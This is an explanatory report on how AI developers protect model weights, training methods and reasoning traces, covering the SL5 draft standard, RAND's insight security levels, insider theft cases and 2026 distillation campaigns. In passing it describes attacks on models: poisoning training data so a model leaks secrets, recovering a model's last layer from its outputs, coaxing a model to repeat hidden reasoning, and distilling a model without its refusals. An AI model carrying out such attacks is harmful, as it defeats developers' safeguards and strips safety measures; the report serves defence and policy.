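Large models run on many chips at once, so the chips also have to authenticate each other and encrypt everything they exchange. An attacker who took over the host computer would then see only encrypted data.

Commercial chips do not yet achieve all of this. The draft SL5 standard (Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026) cites Nvidia's Blackwell generation as an example. Its memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the computer's main processor, when ideally the accelerator would control them itself. Chip makers also leave physical attacks out of the threats they claim to resist. That is a serious omission for weights, because someone with access to the data centre could open a machine and probe the chip.

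An attacker may also be able to misuse approved operations. A chip has to be able to copy blocks of numbers, add them and write out results. Each operation may be harmless, but an attacker who controls their order might combine them into a program that writes out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current products have no mechanism to prevent it. They see two promising remedies. The chip could run operations only in an approved sequence, an approach explored in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Alternatively, the developer could bundle operations into larger units and verify that no unit or combination of units can leak data. The second remedy does not require the chip maker's help, but it may make the developer's software more complicated.

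The developer also has to trust the manufacturer. Someone who alters a chip during production can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. Many of these features have to be in the chip's design before production begins, so a developer cannot fix a weak design with a software update. Thiergart and colleagues therefore urge developers to negotiate with chip makers years before they need the chips.

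### What the SL5 draft would require

The draft standard combines these defences into one design for resisting the most capable states. The task force behind it wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. This first version focuses on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It adapts the US government's catalogue of security controls, so it mainly sets out what a developer would have to add or change.

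All sensitive work would happen on an "SL5 Network" with no connection to outside networks. Weight enclaves within it would hold the most sensitive models and the machines that train or run them. No one could write and run code interactively inside an enclave, and every program would need to be tested and cryptographically signed before it ran there. Researchers could experiment more freely in the rest of the network, where AI systems could also run their own experiments in confined environments.

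Hardware at the edge of each enclave would cap the flow of outgoing data, even if every other defence failed. Under the draft, developers would choose a limit based on the model's size and the threat they face, but the specific threshold is listed as an open question. For example, a limit of about 85 kilobits per second would make the theft of a 1-terabyte model take three years. By the same calculation as before, that would be enough for about 475 people reading at once.

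Developers could save capacity by sending less data out of the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing reasoning traces from answers, or sending only a high-level plan for an experiment and letting a weaker model outside work out the details. They acknowledge that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. A small but dangerous model would need some other protection.

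The buildings would follow an adapted version of US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. "Red Zones" would have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, soundproofing, no windows unless safety codes required them, and no wireless devices. Visitors would enter through pairs of interlocking doors that let in only authorised people. Shielding would block radio emissions, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct data from the faint signals electronics give off. The racks that run protected models would have their own 100-decibel shielding, which reduces a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. It is also an open question whether racks need that much.

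The draft assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Everyone would fill in a detailed disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. SenL-1 and SenL-2 staff would sign ordinary confidentiality agreements and accept periodic criminal-record checks and account audits. At SenL-3, employees would also have to report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on second jobs. SenL-4 adds interviews with the employee and their references, and a duty to report travel. SenL-5 is for custodians of the weights, who would accept intensive monitoring and restrictions on what they do after leaving the company.

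Only SenL-5 staff could enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Two people would have to approve any operation on the weights, and at least one of them would have to be a custodian. The company would rescreen SenL-1 staff every 18 months and custodians every 13 months.

It is unclear whether a company could make this vetting good enough. Governments can consult intelligence files that private employers cannot see, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues say that developers may need government help, perhaps through classified contracts or new legal powers. They also ask whether a company's own security chief can meaningfully certify its facilities.

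The draft has no solution for training one model across several sites. In conventional training, chips may exchange gradients, the calculated corrections to the weights, every few seconds. There is roughly one correction for each weight, so a full set can be about as large as the model. At 1 megabit per second, a single exchange for a 1-terabyte model would take 93 days, as long as stealing the model would take.

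The draft requires each enclave to stay within one facility and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Transfers that exceed the outbound limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could do reinforcement learning separately and exchange gradients once a day by carrying disks between them. They acknowledge that training across several sites may be infeasible. That would matter a great deal to a developer that could not get enough power or chips in one place.

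The wider SL5 Network could still connect different sites through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers. But experts have not settled whether even this would protect a long-distance connection from a leading state. If it would, a later version might relax the rule on disks.

### How well do the leading developers protect their weights?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing security reviews and two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). SL3 should stop most criminal groups, but RAND did not design it to stop a state. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3.

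Anthropic disputed the description of the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because an outsider may be able to learn how a company organises its security in general but can hardly check how many copies of the weights exist or whether the upload limit works. The assessments could therefore be too harsh or too generous. Reuters said it could not independently verify the report.

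Whether the companies fully meet SL3 is therefore uncertain, but there is better evidence that they fall short of SL4. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said the measures for model weights protected against non-state attackers. According to Faisal, Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 was not good enough and did not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer met that standard. This admission carries some weight because it was against the company's interest, and because, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, Anthropic disclosed much of its contents without having to.

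A break-in at OpenAI makes the companies' defences look weaker, although it does not show where they fall on RAND's scale. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported in September that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had got into the company's systems. That does not mean they could reach the weights, which should be behind further barriers. But RAND's 2024 classes may underrate small teams that have an AI model to help them, as this one did.

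Both companies have been hiring from US intelligence to counter foreign spies, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). But Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs could do a lot more and should be required to. Rosen told the newspaper that this would involve isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) notes that such measures could slow the development of new models.

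Standards for data centres have not caught up either. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a gap analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that outside classified settings, existing standards rarely require enough protection against stray emissions. It also warned that monitoring tools designed for ordinary companies may not cope with the volume of data in an AI data centre. In July 2026 NIST published its own draft gap analysis, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). The agenda of a NIST workshop that month included talks on the SL5 draft and on an SL3 standard from RAND. A developer that wants to prove it has reached a given security level may therefore have to wait for an agreed way to test it.

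### Could any system in daily use resist a leading state?

Some people with experience of high-security systems doubt that a developer could protect its model weights from RAND's highest class of attacker. The developer would have to withstand attacks for years while still hiring staff, installing updates and buying new chips, each of which gives the attacker another opportunity. They also argue that no company would accept the necessary isolation while its competitors worked without it. On this view, the only reliable way to prevent the theft of a very dangerous model is not to build it.

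The SL5 draft partly concedes the point about daily use. RAND had assumed that developers would need to keep their models available online, which limits how far developers can isolate those models. The draft drops that assumption, since the public cannot reach anything in the SL5 Network. A model inside the network could help the company's own researchers but could not power a public chatbot. That may suit a developer whose most capable model is worth more for automating AI research than for selling to customers. Parts of the draft are also useful for protecting a model that millions of people use every day, but they do not add up to a complete defence.

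Many state secrets have to be kept for decades, but a model usually loses most of its value to a thief once equally good ones are freely available, perhaps within a few years. This should make the defender's task easier, because a defence that delays a theft for that long has done much of its job. An upload limit can therefore be worth having even if a state could eventually get round it. The argument is weaker for a model that could give its owner a lasting lead, for instance by building better successors, because even a three-year delay would help little if the thief needed the model for only three months.

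No leading developer is known to have lost its best weights to a state, but that doesn't prove current security is good enough. The most capable states rarely get caught, and copying a file leaves the original in place. Tests would provide better evidence, and the draft tells developers to test whether information can get out. But even if a skilled team fails to steal the weights in several months, a state might still succeed in several years.

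Time may be the more immediate problem. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice does not reach SL5, and that on the present course developers will probably automate AI research before they get there. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also led the RAND study, proposes a national programme to speed up work on secure hardware, software, personnel and facilities. It could provide things that a single company cannot easily buy, such as government vetting and chips with stronger protections, but it would have to start well before developers build the models that need it.

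## How can training methods and design know-how be kept secret?

The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so a developer can slow a thief down by limiting how fast data leaves its machines. This does little to protect the methods behind the model. Two thousand pages of plain text come to about 6 megabytes. A connection that would take 93 days to transfer a terabyte of weights could transfer those pages in 48 seconds. Some of the most valuable methods are short enough for a researcher to explain in a conversation.

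In a RAND study published on 20 July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out what a developer would have to do to protect training methods and design know-how, which they call algorithmic insights. They sort these insights into three groups by when a developer uses them.

Some insights improve a model before or during its main training. One example is the "Chinchilla" result, which DeepMind published in 2022. A training run needs more computing if the model has more weights or trains on more text. The researchers found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used, and that a smaller model trained on more text would do better on the same computing budget. They needed a long series of experimental training runs to establish this result, which can be passed on in a sentence.

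Other insights apply after the main training. Low-rank adaptation, for instance, lets developers adjust a finished model with far fewer computing resources. A typical block of weights might be a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. The developer trains two thin grids, of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, instead of the full block, and adds their product to the original weights. Together, the thin grids hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the full block.

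The third group makes a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use. FlashAttention, for example, reorganises the attention calculation so that the chip reads and writes its memory less often. Customers notice only the resulting speed or price. This group also includes chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps and can improve its answers without changing its weights.

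Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest giving particular attention to insights that can be used after a model is trained or while it is running, because they are cheap to apply. A small team could use them to strengthen a public model without paying for a full training run.

### What is a lead worth?

At the rate that RAND cites for 2012 to 2023, with the computing needed for a given result halving every eight months, a two-year lead is worth:

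24 months ÷ 8 months = 3 halvings

2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the compute

A developer with that lead could achieve with $100 million of computing what would cost a rival $800 million, assuming the rival missed every improvement made in those two years. A thief who stole one technique would gain only part of the difference.

Newer estimates of how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined the results of many tests into a single capability score and compared it with each model's training compute and release date. Better algorithms alone raised the score by about 0.297 points a year, while multiplying compute by *e* (about 2.72) raised it by 0.168 points. Reaching the same score therefore took about 6 times less compute each year (*e* raised to the power 0.297 ÷ 0.168). For models at the frontier, the central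 estimate was about 9 times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year.

| Estimate | Saving per year | Value of a six-month lead | Value of a two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every eight months, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | 1.7 times the compute | 8 times |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 1.4 to 2.4 times | 4 to 36 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, all models | About 6 times | 2.4 times | 36 times |
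| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, frontier models | About 9 times | 3 times | 81 times |

These numbers are very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* produced estimates from 1 to 50 times a year, depending on which models it included, and at the low end a lead in algorithms would have no value.

Insights also differ greatly in value, which the average hides. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from replacing an older network design with the transformer. Most of the rest came from the Chinchilla scaling rule. Google and DeepMind published both ideas, so the historical rate is a poor guide to the value of a typical secret. Most secrets probably save a few per cent, though occasionally one changes the whole field.

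The same study found that gains from better algorithms depend on the size of the training run. An earlier estimate put the gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, but for very small runs it could be as low as 20-fold, which is less than chips improved over a similar period. A stolen method may therefore be far more useful to a rival with a large data centre than to one without.

### How would someone steal an insight?

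Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built their list of attacks with 20 specialists. Ten met for two days in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed remotely. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The participants included four security engineers, four security leaders and three specialists in human intelligence (spying through people). Only one was an AI researcher, so AI researchers had little say in the new rules they would have to work under.

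The experts judged, yes or no, whether each class of attacker, from OC1 to OC5, could feasibly use each route and whether defences could stop it. The researchers combined these answers into scores from 1 to 5. A high attack score means most experts thought the attack feasible. It does not measure how often the attack would succeed. The researchers then compared the attack and defence scores to find security levels that were too weak or too strict, and adjusted them. The study's tables do not include the scores, so readers cannot tell how close the votes were.

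The final list has 44 routes. RAND's earlier study of model weights supplied 38 of them, and six are new:

- former employees, who take insights with them in files or in memory
- elicitation, in which a spy draws someone out through apparently innocent conversation
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding a camera or microphone inside it
- shoulder surfing, or reading a screen in person
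- poisoning training data so that a model later copies insights to a place the attacker can reach

Most of these techniques would be nearly useless for stealing weights, because nobody can read a terabyte of numbers off a screen, but they can work very well for stealing a training method that fits on a whiteboard. In a 2016 set of experiments, hired testers tried to read sensitive information in the offices of 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

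The experts thought that even an amateur could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, tampered open-source software or a talkative former employee. These attacks succeed mainly because defenders make mistakes. Tampering with hardware before delivery is much harder, because the attacker needs access to a factory or a shipment.

The experts worried most about secrets leaking through people. AI researchers value open discussion, and they meet people from rival companies at conferences and parties. A researcher may not realize that a detail is secret, especially when a question sounds like professional curiosity. Foreign intelligence services can also bribe or threaten employees, start romantic relationships with them, or train a recruit to become a strong job candidate.

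The mix of specialists may have influenced this ranking, since people who study spying are likely to take it seriously. But the reasoning behind it does not depend on their votes. People have to know an insight to use it. If it can be explained in half an hour, they could reveal it in conversation, and the developer cannot monitor every conversation they have.

### The five insight security levels

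Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same attacker classes that RAND used for weights. The levels are cumulative, and each also assumes suitable protection for the weights, because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. A developer that expects attackers to target mainly the weights might still protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

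ISL1 adds little to ordinary office security. The developer keeps experimental models off the public internet, turns off macros (small programs inside documents, often used to spread malware), and installs software that detects intruders on laptops and networks. Staff sign confidentiality agreements that explicitly cover insights.

At ISL2, the developer applies good practice everywhere. It encrypts every device that holds insights, manages phones centrally, approves browser extensions and bans the use of personal email for sensitive research. When employees leave, it collects their devices, promptly removes their access and reminds them what they may not share. It gives staff a protected way to report security problems. Managers start limiting sensitive results to the teams that need them.

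Employees would begin to notice the security measures at ISL3, which are similar to the rules defence contractors already work under. Each body of secrets becomes a formal compartment with a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. Employees can no longer use personal devices or USB drives for this work, and software restricts copying, printing and screenshots. Monitoring tools track how each person normally works and flag unusual behaviour, such as a sudden rise in downloads. The company runs background checks on new staff in sensitive roles and covers windows through which outsiders could read a whiteboard.

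Under ISL4, the company would move its most sensitive work to machines with no internet connection and give each compartment its own encryption keys. No one could open the most sensitive insights alone. Employees would need approval for foreign travel and for publications that touch on sensitive work, and those with the highest access would have to report relationships that could expose them to pressure. They could work remotely only from approved offices, and guards could search them when they left a secure area. They would also have to take holidays, because a colleague covering for them might notice something wrong.

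At ISL4, the developer can also use "canary traps", which means giving different people slightly different versions of a training recipe and watching for those versions outside the company. The developer can then trace a leaked copy to the person who received it. This works for documents, but probably less well for leaks by conversation, since the speaker may leave out the detail that differs.

ISL5 resembles a secret government programme. People work on protected insights only inside hardened, isolated buildings and cannot discuss them anywhere else, even in private. They need a government clearance or equivalent vetting, similar to what the SL5 draft requires for its highest personnel tier. Anyone in one of the most sensitive compartments cannot belong to another, and the company buys equipment for different compartments from different suppliers. Staff might also have to live on site.

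### Dividing the knowledge

Compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that each person can access only the part they need, is central to keeping training methods and design know-how secret. Hundreds of people use this knowledge every day, so a developer cannot keep it in one guarded place as it can with model weights. It can, however, make sure that few of them know all of it.

Each developer has to decide how to divide up its training methods and design know-how. It might separate network designs from data processing, or current products from future research. It might also separate methods that improve AI in general from those relevant to a dangerous ability.

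Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing. Dr Chen, on another team, chooses what data to collect next, so she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

| Level | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What an attacker gets by taking over her account |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | A colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she saves it to her laptop | The full recipe |
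| ISL1 | She opens the recipe in the training team's repository, as any employee could | The full recipe, and every other team's insights |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the training team's leader, who sends a summary | Her own team's material and the summary |
| ISL3 | Someone authorised for the recipe writes a summary without the techniques or settings, and a monitored channel delivers it | The same, but requests to many compartments would raise an alarm |
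| ISL4 | Two people approve the request, the summary carries a mark unique to her, and the operating system tracks any document she bases on it | The same, even if the attacker controls all her team's servers, and a leaked copy can be traced |
| ISL5 | She does not know who works on the recipe. Administrators pass on her request, two researchers write a summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people deliver it on a disk | The same, and no digital connection leads to the recipe |

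ISL2 brings the biggest improvement for the least money. A stolen password lets an attacker read everything at ISL1, but only one team's files at ISL2. This benefit comes mainly from a change in the developer's habits, which can lapse when a deadline approaches. ISL3 reinforces the habit with software that refuses access.

At ISL5 the attacker has to mount a separate operation against each compartment, so stealing everything gets harder as the number of compartments grows. Working together also gets harder, because five compartments make 10 pairs that may need to exchange information, and ten make 45. Research often advances when someone connects ideas from different areas, and ISL5 makes that very difficult.

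A less obvious drawback is that Dr Chen has to trust that the summary answers the right question. If the training team has misunderstood how its recipe interacts with her data, she cannot see the details that would reveal the mistake. Compartments also do not protect a secret from the people inside them, since the researchers who wrote the recipe still know it when they leave.

These examples are hypothetical. They explain the design well, but nobody has published a test of how much theft it prevents at an AI developer.

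### Where the experts disagreed

The experts broadly agreed on ISL1 and ISL2, and on the need to compartmentalize information and guard against insiders. They disagreed about physical protection. Several with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms, soundproofing and similar measures were necessary or worth the money, but those from the intelligence community mostly thought them essential for protection against states.

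Their different experience may explain much of this. Companies mostly deal with stolen passwords and malicious software, while intelligence officers know of cases in which a state listened to a room for years. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, and American officials did not find it until 1952. A developer can probably put off the shielding if it is worried mainly about criminals, but delay is harder to justify if it is worried about a leading state.

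The experts also argued about productivity. They generally agreed that the threat was real and that strict measures would greatly reduce productivity, but they disagreed about whether protecting the secrets was worth the disruption. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that judgement to each organisation, and do not estimate how much research would be lost at a given level of security.

As a rough example, if strict security slowed research by 10%, a developer would make 21.6 months of progress in two years instead of 24. The measures would leave it further ahead of a rival that does its own research only if they delayed the loss of secrets by more than 2.4 months. That delay seems achievable for a complicated training pipeline, but is much less certain for an idea that competitors can guess from the finished product.

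### What happened when insiders left?

Few thefts of AI methods have reached a verdict. The best documented involves Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*, he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023. Prosecutors said he uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The files described the chips and software that let Google's data centres train large models, so they included hardware designs as well as the kind of know-how RAND studied.

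Ding began copying while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to train large AI models. According to prosecutors cited by Business Today (2026), documents showed plans to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform for China's needs.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The judge upheld the trade-secret convictions, though he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins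 Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding must also pay a fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller reports the fine as $2,500, while Business Today reports it as $25,000.

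In October, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the United States had sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding. He was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The copying lasted almost a year, which is probably the most worrying detail for a developer. The engineer had legitimate access to the files and, by the judge's account, was not especially skilled at copying them. ISL3 includes several measures against this kind of theft, such as alerts for unusual access and software that blocks uploads to outside accounts. Punishment years later cannot recover what was taken, and a sentence of under a year may not deter someone who expects to build a company with it.

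Ding's uploads left a record. Wrongdoing is harder to prove when someone may have carried the information in their memory. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in September 2025 over employees who had moved there. Its later complaint focused on Xuechen Li, a senior engineer who gave a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and other post-training methods, and wanted secrets about xAI's Grok 4 model.

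Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 15 June 2026 and barred xAI from refiling it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). She said xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. Employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and she did not want every such question to risk liability. OpenAI said that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. xAI was still suing Li separately in June, and he has denied wrongdoing.

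The ruling does not establish whether any secret was passed on, but it suggests that a developer will struggle to win against a competitor unless the developer can show what the competitor asked for or received. Job interviews can also easily lead to accidental leaks, because the candidate wants to impress people who understand the work, and the most impressive thing to describe may be an unpublished method. An exit interview that names specific topics to avoid would probably help more than a general reminder about confidentiality.

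### How long can an insight stay secret?

In 2024 some people in the AI field argued that developers should secure their research years before they needed to secure their model weights. They reasoned that a stolen copy of GPT-4 would soon be out of date, but researchers were already working out the methods for far more powerful systems, and later security measures could not undo a leak of those methods.

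They thought that secret methods could become as valuable as having 10 to 100 times as much computing power, while US restrictions on chip exports raised Chinese developers' computing costs perhaps threefold. They also thought the secrets could be protected. Although many employees might know the general idea behind a breakthrough, only dozens would need the details, and a company could vet and monitor that many people. They cited quantitative trading firms as a precedent. An employee of such a firm could give away its advantage in an hour's conversation, yet some firms have kept their advantage for a long time.

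By this estimate, a developer would gain a large advantage only by keeping many improvements secret at once. At one halving every eight months, it would have to keep all of its improvements from a rival for about 27 months to build a tenfold advantage. At the newer rate of sixfold a year, it would take about 15 months. A hundredfold advantage would take twice as long at either rate.

The opposing view is that ideas spread or other researchers rediscover them within months, so strict secrecy achieves little. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fit this view. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024 and hid the model's full reasoning. About four months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a competitive model, R1, along with a description of its methods.

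Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that DeepSeek's models matched leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. They attribute this partly to better algorithms, including distillation from reasoning models. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency. Its reported cost of $5.6 million covered only the final training run of an earlier model, V3, and left out the research and failed experiments before it. Analysts have estimated that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware. Even so, a rival with fewer chips came close very quickly, which can be explained without assuming theft.

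Supporters of an early lockdown warned that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, but it is hard to say whether they were right. States seldom reveal what they have stolen, and a Chinese developer with a similar method might have copied it, inferred it from a product or discovered it independently.

The examples of fast rediscovery have a similar weakness, because they include only ideas that became public. A training trick that leaves no trace in a model's answers could stay secret for years, and outsiders would not know to count it. The biggest recorded gains also came from published work, which everyone could adopt at once. Leading developers now publish much less, so new methods may spread more slowly than earlier ones did.

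Both sides may be partly right, because some parts of a method are easier to keep secret than others. The general idea tends to leak first, through a product, a paper or a conversation. The exact settings, working code and record of failed attempts are harder to guess and take longer to rebuild. A developer that expects the idea to leak within months could still gain from protecting those details. It could do much of that at ISL2 or ISL3, which would hinder research only moderately.

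The case for ISL4 or ISL5 depends more on future insights than on today's methods, some of which will be worth little within weeks or months. A secure building and a system for vetting staff can take years to set up, so a developer cannot wait for a breakthrough before deciding to protect it at that level. It would have to accept the cost in advance, based on a guess about how valuable its future discoveries will be and how soon someone else would make them.

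## What can outsiders learn from a model's answers and reasoning?

A developer can protect its weights and methods well and still give away part of their value, because it sends its model's answers to anyone who pays for them. A competitor can study those answers or train its own model on them without breaking into the developer's systems. The developer cannot stop sending answers without giving up its product.

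For a time, outsiders could calculate part of a commercial model's weights from its outputs. Carlini and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. This layer is a large grid of weights. To choose the next token, the model multiplies a list of internal numbers by the grid and gets a score for every token in its vocabulary. In one of the models, the list held 2,048 numbers while the vocabulary had tens of thousands of tokens, so the scores could vary in only 2,048 independent ways. By collecting enough scores, the researchers could work out the length of the list and reconstruct the grid, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

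"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" estimated that extracting the last layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public interface would cost less than $2,000. The last layer is a small part of a model, and the method did not recover the earlier layers. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack. Developers now worry more about distillation, which copies a model's abilities without copying its weights.

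### Training one model on another's answers

In distillation, one model (the "teacher") supplies training material for another (the "student"). The student's developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers, and adjusts the student's weights until the student tends to write what the teacher wrote. The two models can have quite different designs, and the student's developer never sees the teacher's weights.

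Developers routinely train smaller models on the outputs of their own larger ones, because the smaller models are cheaper to run. This can take surprisingly little data. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had turned several small public models into capable reasoners with about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its own model R1.

The student's developer still has to do much of the work, because imitating a few million answers will not turn a weak base model into a leading one. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, the result depends partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the developer can get, how much computing it has for training, and how good the student was to begin with.

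The Forum's brief also warns that a student can acquire a teacher's abilities without its safety measures. For example, a distiller can leave refusals out of the training data. The developer's account bans and filters don't apply to the student either, just as they don't apply to stolen weights.

### Why reasoning traces teach more than final answers

A teacher model's reasoning trace shows the approaches it abandoned and the mistakes it corrected, which its final answer leaves out. If the answer to a maths problem is 17, a student model trained on the answer alone has one number to imitate. A trace of 3,000 tokens gives it 3,000 predictions to practise, many of which involve deciding what to try or check next.

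Anthropic trained one student model on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of them, according to 许 (2026) in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, the student trained on full traces scored 80.4% and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. OpenAI found a similar gap in coding and defensive security work, according to O’Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

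These results explain why developers hide or summarise the reasoning, and why this is only a partial defence. A student that solves more than 70% of the tasks is still very useful. Distillers can also train on a teacher's ordinary answers, which the developer has to show to customers.

Hiding a model's reasoning is technically awkward because the model often needs it later in the same conversation. One solution is to send the customer's software an encrypted copy or a coded reference, which the software returns with the next message. The model can still read the reasoning even though the customer cannot, so an attacker who cannot break the encryption may try to persuade the model to repeat it.

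### The campaigns that developers reported in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude through over 16 million exchanges (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

DeepSeek made relatively few requests, but some were well chosen. Its accounts asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, so that the student model improves on its own attempts instead of only imitating the teacher's. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic released a new model, and it redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

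Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The three companies used proxy services, which open accounts under false identities and resell access. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

The numbers were much larger by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese developers. The daily averages below are each total divided by the number of days in its period, counting May to July as 92 days.

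| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day | How it collected the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million | Made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 | Passed its own customers' requests to Claude and saved at least some of the exchanges |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 | Passed on selected requests from users of coding tools |
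| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | Captured reasoning traces and had Claude clean them for training |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | Replayed its users' coding sessions through Claude |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Not given | Bought other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Not given | Ran a proxy service through a shell company |

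The totals alone are misleading because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total was less than a tenth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate was more than half as high. Not every exchange produces a new training example, since Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day stretch to clean traces it had already collected.

Moonshot's customers thought they were using its Kimi models. In one ten-day period, the company forwarded almost 300,000 of their requests to Anthropic and showed them Claude's answers. Some of the requests contained passwords and other sensitive data, so the practice copied Anthropic's model and also exposed customers' data.

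Other American developers report the same problem. Google noted a rise in distillation attempts in the last quarter of 2025, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, described an effort to extract hidden reasoning that had begun by early July. OpenAI linked parts of the effort to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence for the link.

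### What the US agencies said, and how China replied

In September the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them.

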